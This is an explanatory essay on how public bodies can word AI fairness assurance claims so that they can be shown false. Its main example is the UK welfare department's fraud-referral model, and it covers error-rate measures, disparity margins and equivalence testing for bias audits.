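# Making public-sector AI assurance claims specific enough to be falsified

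## What an assurance claim is and when it can be shown false

An assurance claim is a public body's statement that an AI system it uses meets some standard, such as one for safety, accuracy or fairness. Governments publish these claims about systems that, for example, decide which benefit applications get a second look. The term comes from the wider field of AI assurance, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". The measuring and evaluating mostly happen out of public view, and the public often sees only one sentence, such as "the model was tested for bias".

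Suppose a government makes that statement about a model that looks for benefit fraud. What could anyone observe that would prove it wrong?

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and lets new claimants ask for an advance on their first payment. A machine-learning model scores these requests for risk of fraud and refers the high-scoring ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model's entry in a public register of government algorithms, contains two assurances. The first is that "regular fairness assessment, including statistical analysis, is conducted". The second is that there are "minimal concerns" about the model discriminating against honest claimants, treating them unfairly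 or otherwise harming them. Very different evidence would count against each assurance.

### Process, result and outcome

The first statement is a process claim, which is a claim that an activity took place. It is false only if nobody carried out the activity or, given the word "regular", if they did it once and stopped. The assessment's findings don't affect whether the claim is true.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the fairness assessment behind the register entry, found disparities between groups. It divides one group's rate by another's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44, and reviewers confirmed their referrals only 0.58 times as often. For claimants aged 66 and over the referral ratio was 49.24, but they made up 0.1%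 of the data, and the department rightly urges caution about that number. The statement "fairness assessment is conducted" would be true whatever these ratios were. Similarly, US agencies answer yes-or-no questions about testing in their public lists of AI uses, and a "yes" can be true whatever the tests found.

"Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred" is a result claim, meaning a claim about what a test found. Anyone with the data can redo the division, and the claim is false if the answer is, for example, 3.1.

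"Minimal concerns" belongs to a third kind, the outcome claim, which is a claim that people are treated fairly in practice. Whether it is true depends on the model and also on the employee who reads the file, the wait for the money and the chance of a wrongful refusal. The department gave evidence on some of this. Reviewers see no risk score and do not know that the model sent them the case, and when they approve a flagged request the median delay is one day. But the department never said how bad the results would have to be for concerns to stop being minimal. It did set a threshold for individual disparities, labelling a ratio "notable" if it fell outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. Six of its eight comparisons of referral rates did. The department acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but kept the words "minimal concern"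 in the same document.

### What a claim forbids

A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The idea that a serious claim must be falsifiable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture on his own early work, Popper (1957) recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that this ease was a weakness, because Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child and equally a man who dies trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would shift by a calculable amount, and astronomers at the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it by finding no shift. Popper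 concluded that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is.

As the department explains how it reads its own numbers, no result would show the claim of "minimal concerns" to be false. If a group has a higher referral rate and reviewers also confirm its referrals more often, the two measures are consistent and the outcome is "good". If the measures disagree, the department explores further, after which it may judge the disparity reasonable or may retrain the model. Popper used the term "conventionalist stratagem" for rescuing a theory by reinterpreting it after the evidence arrives, and he thought such a rescue was always possible and always damaging. The department may have settled on its reading before it saw the results, but an outsider would have much the same difficulty showing the claim false.

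A claim can be specific enough to be falsified without including a number. The department also states that there is "always a human intervention and decision", which would be refuted by a single request that the software declined by itself. The department has made a similar commitment about a model it is trying out for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department says staff will make all the decisions.

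A single word can narrow what a claim rules out, though. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals proved correct, and what the rates were by protected characteristic (an attribute, such as age, race or disability, on which UK equality law bars discrimination). The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no rates. The statement is falsifiable, but because of the word "directly" it does not rule out a model that refers requests to an employee, as the advances model does.

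An unfalsifiable assurance can still be true. Popper made the same point about the theories of Freud and Adler, who he thought had seen some things correctly. The advances model may be perfectly defensible, but the phrase "minimal concerns" would read the same if the model were indefensible.

### Whether the test could have found the fault

Falsifiability is a property of the claim itself, so a falsifiable claim can still rest on a weak test. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has tried to address this problem. In a seminar talk, Mayo (2024) said that there is evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it has passed a test "that would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". She calls that probability the severity of the test. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) divides the requirement into two conditions. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and, with high probability,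 the hypothesis would not have passed so well if it were false. Most published bias testing addresses the first condition. To meet the second, a test must have had a high probability of detecting unfairness if the model had been unfair.

Whether the assessment of the advances model could have revealed unfairness depends on the kind of unfairness. Age was the only protected characteristic that the department tested, and that test could detect a disparity and found one. Claimants can answer optional questions about ethnicity, disability and other characteristics, but too few of those referred had done so to meet the department's 70% threshold for using the answers. The department looked at nationality, couple status and self-reported illness instead, and warned that none of these can stand in for a protected characteristic. The assessment therefore could not have detected even a large disparity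 by race, so it is no evidence against one.

A claim can also pass too easily when it is tested against the wrong alternative. In Mayo's example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" but does almost nothing to establish that 90% of swans are white. The department reports that its model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a comparison sample. This is decent evidence that the model beats untargeted checking, but it is not evidence about which groups are affected by the model's mistakes.

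*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives an example of such a test. The test checks whether a model meant to predict one thing, such as success on a course, is really predicting another, such as race. It adjusts the model's scores to suit each target, measures how badly they predict it, and certifies the model only if the errors are reliably larger for the target it should not be predicting. A model with the flaw will therefore probably not be certified. On admissions data, the test certified a model with respect to gender but not race. Coston stresses that the second result is not evidence against the model, but an inconclusive test still gives no assurance. With official bias statements, the default tends to be the reverse, and a lack of evidence of bias is taken to mean that there is none.

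Many Bayesian statisticians reject Mayo's account. They hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under the competing hypotheses, not on how the researcher came to run or select the test. Mayo replies that someone who tries many analyses and reports the best-looking one has not put the claim at risk. Her rule seems safer for public assurance, because the body making the claim usually also chooses which analysis to publish. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) recounts a different objection. If a broad theory passes only when every one of its local claims passes, it becomes less likely to pass with each claim added. The same problem affects the claim that "the system is fair". If a sound system is given five independent tests, each with a one-in-twenty chance of failing it by accident, it has about a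 23% chance of failing at least one. An agency that promises fairness in general therefore has to say which failures would count against its claim.

Bias is easier to assess than much else that people want to know about AI. *Position* (2026) is sceptical of most current AI safety testing, and calls an assurance fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the step from what was measured to what is claimed. But it says that testing a system's behaviour is often adequate for some properties, including demographic bias. The difficulties with bias mostly concern disclosure and the choice of measure.

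### Four measures

Take an invented model that screens 1,000 requests for advances, 50 of them fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |

The selection rate is the share of all requests that the model flags, 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent requests that it misses, 20 of 50, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent, 30 of 125, or 24%.

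The choice of denominator greatly affects a percentage and can mislead readers. The 95 honest applicants under suspicion are 10% of all honest applicants and 76% of everyone under suspicion, and an official could truthfully quote either figure.

The department's assessment reported the selection rate as the "predicted positive rate" and precision as the "true discovery rate". It did not compare false positive rates, which an honest claimant would presumably care about most. These can be roughly estimated by multiplying the selection rate by (1 − precision), which gives wrongly flagged requests as a share of all requests, and then dividing by the legitimate share of requests.

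The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, with about the same precision for both groups (a ratio of 0.97, not statistically different from 1). The rate of wrong flags must therefore have been higher for non-UK nationals by at least the same factor. If fraud is uncommon in both groups, an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest UK national. That assumption looks reasonable, since the department puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion advanced. The department did treat this gap as a reason to retrain the model.

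The model flagged requests from couples 0.83 times as often as those from single claimants, and reviewers confirmed the referrals only 0.24 times as often. Because both ratios are below 1, the department classed them as consistent and the outcome as "good". Couples could still be wrongly flagged more often than single claimants. The published tables give only ratios, so suppose, with invented starting figures, that the model flags 10 of every 100 requests from single claimants and reviewers confirm 4, leaving 6 wrong flags. The ratios then give 8.3 flags per 100 requests from couples, of which reviewers confirm 0.8, leaving 7.5 wrong. Couples receive more wrong flags per 100 requests whenever reviewers confirm more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals. A rule that checks only whether both ratios fall on the same side of 1 can therefore pass a group that is wrongly flagged more often,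 so it is not what Mayo calls a severe test for that fault.

All four measures also depend on knowing which requests were fraudulent. The department's figures treat a referral as correct if the reviewer refused payment, so a legitimate request that a reviewer wrongly refuses is counted as detected fraud. Coston notes a related problem in the department's fraud detection, where the outcome used for prediction was any inaccuracy in a claim, which mixes fraud with honest error. False negatives are even harder to identify, because nobody normally investigates requests that the model lets through. The department sensibly also sends reviewers a random sample of low-risk requests.

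### Who makes these claims and who leans on them

Agencies make assurance claims about systems they run, vendors about systems they sell, and auditors about systems they are paid to examine. The department built, operated and tested the advances model itself. One of its directors general, Neil Couling, had promised MPs that teams not running the system would oversee the analyses against independently set standards, which would make the tests more severe. According to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, he also said that the point of publishing was to let Parliament see that there was nothing to worry about, which presumed the result of an analysis that did not yet exist.

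The people who rely on such claims, including legislators, courts, campaigners, claimants and other public bodies, can seldom repeat the test. An assurance can also be stated with more certainty as it passes between them. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK after Brexit, closed an inquiry into whether the advances model discriminates by nationality. The IMA's grounds, set out in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), were a site visit, classified information that it could not describe, the department's own fairness assessment and register entry, and reports by two other watchdogs. The IMA was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and concluded that the EU citizens it protects are not at "any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage".

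A model can ignore nationality and still flag foreigners more often by using other details of a claim that are correlated with nationality. The fairness assessment the authority consulted contains the 2.27 figure. The two statements may be compatible, because non-UK nationals are a wider group than the citizens the authority protects, and perhaps the authority does not regard a referral and a day's delay as a disadvantage. Its published decision does not define "disadvantage", so a reader cannot tell.

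### Claims that no number settles

Some legitimate assurances will never have an error rate. An agency may say that it consulted the people a system affects, or that its reviewers consider each case properly. Readers have to judge these claims by quality, and demanding a percentage would only encourage agencies to count meetings. Such claims can still be shown false. "We consulted claimants before deployment" is false if the first meeting came after launch, or if only contractors attended. An agency could go further and commit to publishing every objection it heard, with a reply to each, and omitting even one would then refute the claim. People will still disagree about whether the consultation was good, but they would be able to read the objections and replies.

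## The parts that a claim of "tested for bias" must state

If an agency publishes the claim "we tested our fraud model for bias", the claim is false only if the agency ran no test. The agency has to add eleven details before a test result could contradict the claim. Most take only a few words. Whether the model passes depends largely on two of them, the measure and the margin (the largest disparity the claim allows).

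One invented example illustrates all eleven parts. A benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for fraud investigation. To check the model, officers fully reviewed a random sample of claims without knowing which it had flagged, and identified 10,000 claimants who were entitled to everything they had received. Of these, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B. The model had flagged 400 of those in group A and 130 of those in group B. All 530 flags were mistakes, so the false positive rate is 5.0% in group A and 6.5% in group B.

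### The system, the decision and the people

The claim must state which version of the model was tested, because agencies retrain models. Most fraud models produce a score, so the claim must also state the cut-off above which the agency acts. Moving the cut-off changes the error rates even if the model stays the same. The choice of cut-off came up in the best-known dispute about algorithmic bias, over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica used a cut-off of 4 for "high risk" and reported racial bias, and some critics said that 7 would have been more suitable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that error rates differed by race at both cut-offs, but another model might look fair at one and unfair at the other.

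The agency must also state what happens to people the model flags, because that determines which mistakes do harm. In the example, a flag suspends payment until an investigator clears the claim, so flagging an honest person is the harmful mistake. Chouldechova points out that some criminal justice tools direct extra help to people with high scores. A tool like that does harm when it misses someone who needs the help.

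The agency should also state which population of claims it sampled, because a model that works well on new housing claims may behave differently on renewals. It should name the groups it compared and explain how it knows who belongs to them. Publishing only the overall false positive rate, 5.3% in the example, would hide the gap between groups. Merging groups can also hide a gap. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise a popular fairness metric for comparing the majority with everyone else, when the US employment rule behind it compares each group with whichever group does best.

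Some gaps shrink when the comparison is restricted to people in similar circumstances, and somebody has to decide which circumstances count. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, give the example of location. An insurer can reasonably charge more for flood cover in a wet area than in a desert, but a lender that marks down everyone in a poor neighbourhood is using geography as a stand-in for disadvantage. They regard the choice as a value judgement that statistics cannot settle, and want the party with authority over it to decide before anyone looks at the outcomes. For simplicity, the invented agency compares all eligible claimants.

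The agency must say who decided which claims were honest and whether they could see the model's output, because a small flaw in those decisions can hide a disparity. Suppose the reviewing officers were harsher on group B and wrongly confirmed 30 of its 130 mistaken flags as fraud. Those 30 people would no longer be counted as eligible claimants, so group B's false positive rate would fall to 100 out of 1,970, or 5.1%, and the gap would almost disappear.

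With these details added, the claim might read: "We tested version 3.2 of our claim-screening model, which suspends payments, for bias between groups A and B among new housing claimants whose eligibility had been independently checked by officers." This is much better than the original, but no result could contradict it yet.

### The choice of measure decides the verdict

Suppose the agency now turns to the US four-fifths rule, the best-known benchmark for disparities. The rule comes from employment law and compares groups' selection rates, such as the share of applicants an employer hires. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the hiring procedure disadvantages that group.

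To apply the rule to fraud checks, the agency needs an equivalent of being hired, and the natural choice is not being flagged. The model leaves 95.0% of eligible claimants in group A unflagged and 93.5% in group B. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.98, well above the 0.80 that the rule requires, so the model passes. But it wrongly flags 5.0% of eligible claimants in group A and 6.5% in group B, which makes wrongful flags 30% more common in group B.

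Both figures describe the same 530 mistakes. The first looks mild because it compares the shares of people the model does not flag. Both shares are close to 100%, so their ratio changes little even when the error rates differ a lot. If group A's wrongful-flag rate stayed at 5%, the ratio would fall below 0.80 only once the model wrongly flagged more than 24% of eligible claimants in group B, nearly five times group A's rate.

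Watkins and colleagues point out that swapping "yes" outcomes for "no" outcomes changes the ratio. If the outcome is wrongful flags and the lower rate is divided by the higher, the ratio is 0.77 and the model fails. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions treated referral ratios outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as "notable", so it would have had to label a ratio of 1.30 notable.

An agency must also choose whether to compare groups by ratio or by difference. A gap of 1.5 percentage points sounds smaller than "30% more common", though both correctly describe the same result. Either measure can mislead on its own. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.5% of group A, a limit of 2 points on the difference would let it wrongly flag group B almost five times as often. If it wrongly flagged 5 people in a million in one group and 10 in a million in the other, the ratio would be 2.0, which looks alarming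 even though hardly anyone would be affected. Publishing the rate for each group is safest.

For a model that suspends payments, the false positive rate among eligible claimants seems the right measure, since it reflects the harm to people who have done nothing wrong, and the invented agency uses it. A department more worried about uneven enforcement might prefer to compare the share of fraud that the model misses in each group. It would then also need data on the fraudulent claims that officers found in the same review, which the count of 10,000 eligible claimants excludes.

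### Why the measures conflict

This matters mainly because usually no model, however good, can satisfy every measure at once, for arithmetic reasons.

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova's term for precision, the share of flags that are correct, is positive predictive value, or PPV. Among N claimants there are pN frauds, of which the model catches a share of 1 − FNR, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, that is two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N honest claimants gives the false positive rate:

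FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two terms are identical for both, so if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too. A new example has two groups of 1,000 claimants each, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 60 | 120 |
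| All flags | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | 80 |
| Honest claimants | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 10.0% |

The agency could announce that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the model catches the same share of fraud in each. A campaigner could reply that honest people in the second group are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the first, and both would be right.

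The agency could lower the second group's false positive rate to 4.4%, but only by changing the model's precision or the share of fraud it catches in that group. If the model still caught 60% of the fraud there, its precision would have to rise to 77%, so a flag would be stronger evidence of fraud in the second group than in the first. If precision stayed at 60%, the model could catch only 27% of the fraud in the second group, compared with 60% in the first.

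COMPAS fits this pattern. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants reoffended, against 39% of white defendants, and a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. If COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was close to 2 because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. ProPublica measured error rates, the tool's developer measured precision, and both calculated correctly.

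Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: a score should correspond to the same probability in every group, people who turn out positive (fraudulent, say) should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. A system that nearly satisfies all three must be close to one of those two cases. The theorem also covers human decision-makers, so an agency can't escape the conflict by going back to caseworkers.

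The mathematics does not determine which measure to prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. It also takes the base rates as given. In practice, those rates come from records, and if investigators have looked harder at one group for years, the records will show more fraud in that group whether or not it commits more. An agency that blames a disparity on base rates therefore needs separate evidence that the underlying rates differ. A fully reviewed random sample would be good evidence, unlike a list of past prosecutions.

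The law may also narrow the choice of measure. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, warn that researchers often take a measure from the machine-learning literature without checking that it matches the standard a regulator enforces. The test result may then have no bearing on whether anyone broke the rules.

### Where a margin can come from

The invented agency could now claim that its model has "no disparity in false positive rates". This is falsifiable but almost certainly false, because two groups rarely have exactly the same error rate, and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial difference. The agency needs to say how large a difference it would regard as a failure.

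Huang and Hooker's study of 34 Illinois car insurers illustrates the distinction. They tested whether factors used to set prices were acting as a proxy for race. The usual formula detected no such effect at any insurer. The corrected formula found a statistically detectable effect at all 34, but only 16 exceeded the threshold for an effect large enough to matter. Without that threshold, a regulator would have had to treat all 34 alike. The data covered postal areas rather than individual customers, so Huang and Hooker offer the result as an illustration, not a verdict on any company.

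The law is one source of margins, usually the four-fifths rule in the US. Four federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the workplace discrimination regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), jointly adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The regulations of the EEOC (1978) are more flexible than the rule's reputation suggests. A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The agencies may also infer adverse impact if an employer has failed to keep the data and a group is under-represented in its workforce, but public bodies that say nothing about their AI systems face no such inference.

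Even in employment cases, applying the rule is only the first step, because an employer can then justify the procedure. Watkins and colleagues describe it as a tool for regulators with limited resources and report that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

Its future is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office reasoned in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer intended, and so push employers to make decisions by race. It also acknowledged that the guidelines are "still in effect today". The EEOC intends to rescind its version. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The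 EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Rescission would have a limited effect. The EEOC has said that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, and the Labor Department has a parallel copy in its own regulations. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the guidelines interpret, would still let workers sue over practices with unequal effects. The four-fifths rule is about employment, so an agency that applies it to a benefits model does so voluntarily and should state which rate it used.

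An agency can also base the margin on the process the model replaces. Suppose caseworkers choosing claims by hand wrongly flagged 6% of eligible claimants in group A and 8% in group B. The agency could promise that the model's gap will stay below those 2 percentage points. Most people would accept "no worse than before" as a minimum. But if the caseworkers were prejudiced, the margin preserves their prejudice as the standard. It also requires the agency to have measured its caseworkers' mistakes, and many won't have.

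The third source is the harm that wrong flags cause. Among 2,000 eligible claimants in group B, a gap of 2 percentage points means that 40 more are wrongly flagged than would be at group A's rate. If 200,000 eligible people in group B claim each year, that is 4,000 more people. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a flag does. A day's delay is a nuisance, but someone left without housing money for four weeks could lose their home, and a 2-point margin would then be hard to defend.

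Cost estimates are rarely exact. For tools like COMPAS, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly labelling someone high risk. A range that wide can rule out some margins but can't narrow them to one. The invented agency chooses a margin of 2 points because that was the caseworkers' gap, and shortens the suspension to three days.

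### The case against fixed thresholds

Many statisticians dislike fixed thresholds, and evidence supports their view. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities in which they knew which decision systems were fair. When they used a threshold carried over from another population, up to 21.0% of the fair systems wrongly failed, although the intended rate was 5%. Setting the threshold separately for each population brought this down to between 3.4% and 6.2%. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) similarly reports that a threshold tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to another.

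The 21% figure partly reflects Jafta and colleagues' measure, which compares similar people living in different areas. Even a fair system scores above zero on it, by an amount that depends on local geography. A plain gap in false positive rates does not have that particular defect. But their broader conclusion, that regulators should standardise the procedure and let the number vary, seems right for simpler measures too. A gap of two percentage points is less than half the error rate of a model that wrongly flags 5% of people, but four times that of a model that wrongly flags 0.5%.

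The recalibrated audit also detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, down from 27.4% with the borrowed threshold, so passing such an audit is weak evidence that a system is fair.

The other complaint is that people game thresholds. In the example, the agency could bring both rates to 6.5% by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. Jafta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that redrawing the boundaries between areas can steer location-based measures towards a chosen result. Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that firms that expect to be held to equal outcomes invest less in making their models accurate. The Justice Department objects to the employment guidelines because it fears that employers will adjust whom they hire to keep the statistics in line. That worry applies most directly to selection rates, and less to a comparison restricted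 to eligible claimants, because none of them should have been flagged.

The usual reply is that agencies don't need a universal number. Each can choose a margin that suits its own system, as long as it publishes the margin before the test. This answers the complaint about context fairly well, and recent statistical proposals work the same way. Huang and Hooker fix every design choice in advance. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) start from a tolerance set beforehand, because they think the right one depends on the legal, ethical or practical setting. The order matters because, as Jafta and colleagues explain, a choice made after seeing the outcomes "could be tuned to produce any desired verdict".

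Publishing a margin only partly prevents gaming, because an agency can still choose a very generous one. But legislators need no statistical training to ask why a published margin is 10 points. A more serious problem is that an agency could run the test privately, see a gap of 1.5 points and then announce a margin of 2. The best protection is to publish the margin before the test data exist. For a test on claims made from January 2026 onwards, that means publishing by December 2025. The assurance claim can also cap the rate for each group, to stop the agency from closing the gap by treating group A worse. The invented agency sets the cap at 8%, the caseworkers' rate for group B.

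### What would refute the claim, and what happens then

The agency should publish the raw counts along with the percentages, and a range of uncertainty around the gap. Here the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of values compatible with the data, runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 points. The claim also needs a date and an expiry date, because claimants and models change. A year is a reasonable limit, or less if the agency retrains the model or changes the cut-off.

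The refuting condition has to allow for chance, which affects the measured gap. Tang and colleagues distinguish between audits designed to avoid false accusations and audits designed to avoid missing real violations. To avoid false accusations, an agency could treat the claim as refuted only if the whole range of uncertainty lies above 2 points, which would require a measured gap of about 3.3 points with a sample of this size. To avoid missing real violations, it could treat the claim as refuted as soon as the measured gap reaches 2 points, and accept an occasional false alarm. The second approach seems better for a system that stops people's payments, and the invented agency adopts it.

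Finally, the agency has to say what it will do if the condition is met. "We will review the findings" does not commit it to any change, but claimants can check for themselves whether it has kept a commitment to stop suspending payments within 30 days.

| Part | Vague claim | Finished claim (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | "Our fraud model" | Claim-screening model, version 3.2, flagging scores above 70 |
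| Decision it feeds | Not stated | A flag suspends payment for up to three days while an investigator checks the claim |
| Population | Not stated | New housing claims, nationwide, January to June 2026 |
| Groups compared | Not stated | Groups A and B, as recorded on the claim form |
| Source of correct answers | Not stated | Full review of a random sample by officers who could not see the flags |
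| Measure | "Bias" | False positive rate: the share of eligible claimants whom the model flags |
| Margin | Not stated | Gap below 2 percentage points and neither rate above 8%; published December 2025 |
| Sample and uncertainty | Not stated | 400 of 8,000 (5.0%) and 130 of 2,000 (6.5%); gap 1.5 points, 95% interval 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Date and expiry | Not stated | Tested July 2026; expires July 2027, or earlier if the model or cut-off changes |
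| Refuting condition | None | Any test on these terms, by anyone, that measures a gap of 2 points or more, or a rate above 8% |
| Action if refuted | Not stated | Stop suspending payments on flags within 30 days, publish the result and recheck open cases |

The finished claim could be proved false, but the July test has not shown that it is true. Huang and Hooker's protocol allows three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The invented agency would get the third, because its measured gap is inside the margin but the top of its range is outside. It can report a gap of 1.5 points in its sample, but it does not yet have evidence that the gap among all its eligible claimants is below 2.

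## How much data a claim of no disparity needs

The invented agency's July test measured a gap of 1.5 percentage points between the false positive rates of groups A and B, and the agency had promised a gap below 2. But the agency tested only a sample, and another sample would have given a different gap. The standard error is the usual estimate of how much the result varies from one random sample to the next:

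SE = √[pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB]

Here p is a group's false positive rate and n is the number of its eligible claimants in the sample. With 400 wrong flags among 8,000 people in group A and 130 among 2,000 in group B, the standard error is 0.60 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from group B, because it is smaller. Doubling the sample from group A would reduce the standard error only to 0.58 points.

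The agency's published range of 0.3 to 2.7 points is a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. Because the range excludes zero, the agency has fairly good evidence that the model's error rates differ between the groups. It could not tell from the test whether the gap is below 2 points, since the range includes values on both sides of 2.

### What "no significant difference" means

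Suppose the agency had reviewed a tenth as many claims and found the same rates, with 40 wrong flags among 800 people in group A and 13 among 200 in group B. The interval would run from about −2.2 to 5.2 points. This interval includes zero, so the agency could truthfully announce that it found "no significant difference" between the groups, a more reassuring result that it would get only because it reviewed fewer claims. The data would also be compatible with a gap of 5 points, which would mean that the model wrongly flags people in group B twice as often as people in group A.

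A conventional significance test assumes that the gap is zero and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. Such a test can provide evidence against the assumption but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (2025) adds that many "non-significant" results would probably have been significant with a larger sample.

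London's Metropolitan Police made this mistake about live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In a statement quoted by Security Matters, the force reported that differences between groups were not statistically significant at its chosen threshold, and added, "This means performance was the same across race and gender." Professor Pete Fussey objected that the force was relying on just seven false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

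Seven false matches are too few to rule out a disparity. If they were divided between two groups of equal size, a standard exact test would find a significant difference only if all seven fell on one group. Even if the system were three times as likely to misidentify people in one group, all seven would fall on that group only about 13% of the time, so the test would usually miss the problem. The same testing found a significant imbalance against Black people at lower thresholds, where the system made more false matches. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* words a similar finding about another system more carefully, reporting only that the observed differences were not significant at two thresholds.

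### Putting the burden on the agency

Drug regulators have long had this problem with generic medicines. A manufacturer has to show that its copy works as well as the original, and it could "find no difference" by running a tiny trial. The regulators' answer was equivalence testing, which Huang and Hooker recommend for bias audits. It reverses the starting assumption. The agency must assume that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and it passes only if the data would be surprising under that assumption:

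Starting assumption: gap ≤ −2 points or gap ≥ 2 points
Claim to establish: −2 points < gap < 2 points

The agency checks whether the whole confidence interval fits between −2 and 2 points. With a 95% interval, a model whose true gap is exactly 2 points has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Huang and Hooker's version uses a 90% interval, which raises that limit to 5%. The July result fails both versions because its 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5.

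If the agency only needs to show that group B is not treated much worse than group A, it can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the upper end of the interval. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes this as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants. An agency that doesn't know in advance which group might fare worse should use the two-sided version.

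With a sample like July's, a measured gap below about 0.9 points would support the invented agency's claim, and a gap between 0.9 and the refuting value of 2 would leave it unresolved. An unresolved result does not count as a pass, and Huang and Hooker say it should lead to more data collection or another step the agency specified beforehand.

Under this requirement, a small programme could run a perfectly fair model and never have enough claimants to prove it. *Superiority and non-inferiority* points out that the sample needed to rule out a difference of a given size is about the same as the sample needed to detect one, so a test too small to show that a fair model is fair is also too small to detect an unfair one reliably. A programme in this position should publish the interval and say that the matter is unresolved.

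### How many people

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2P(1 − P)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

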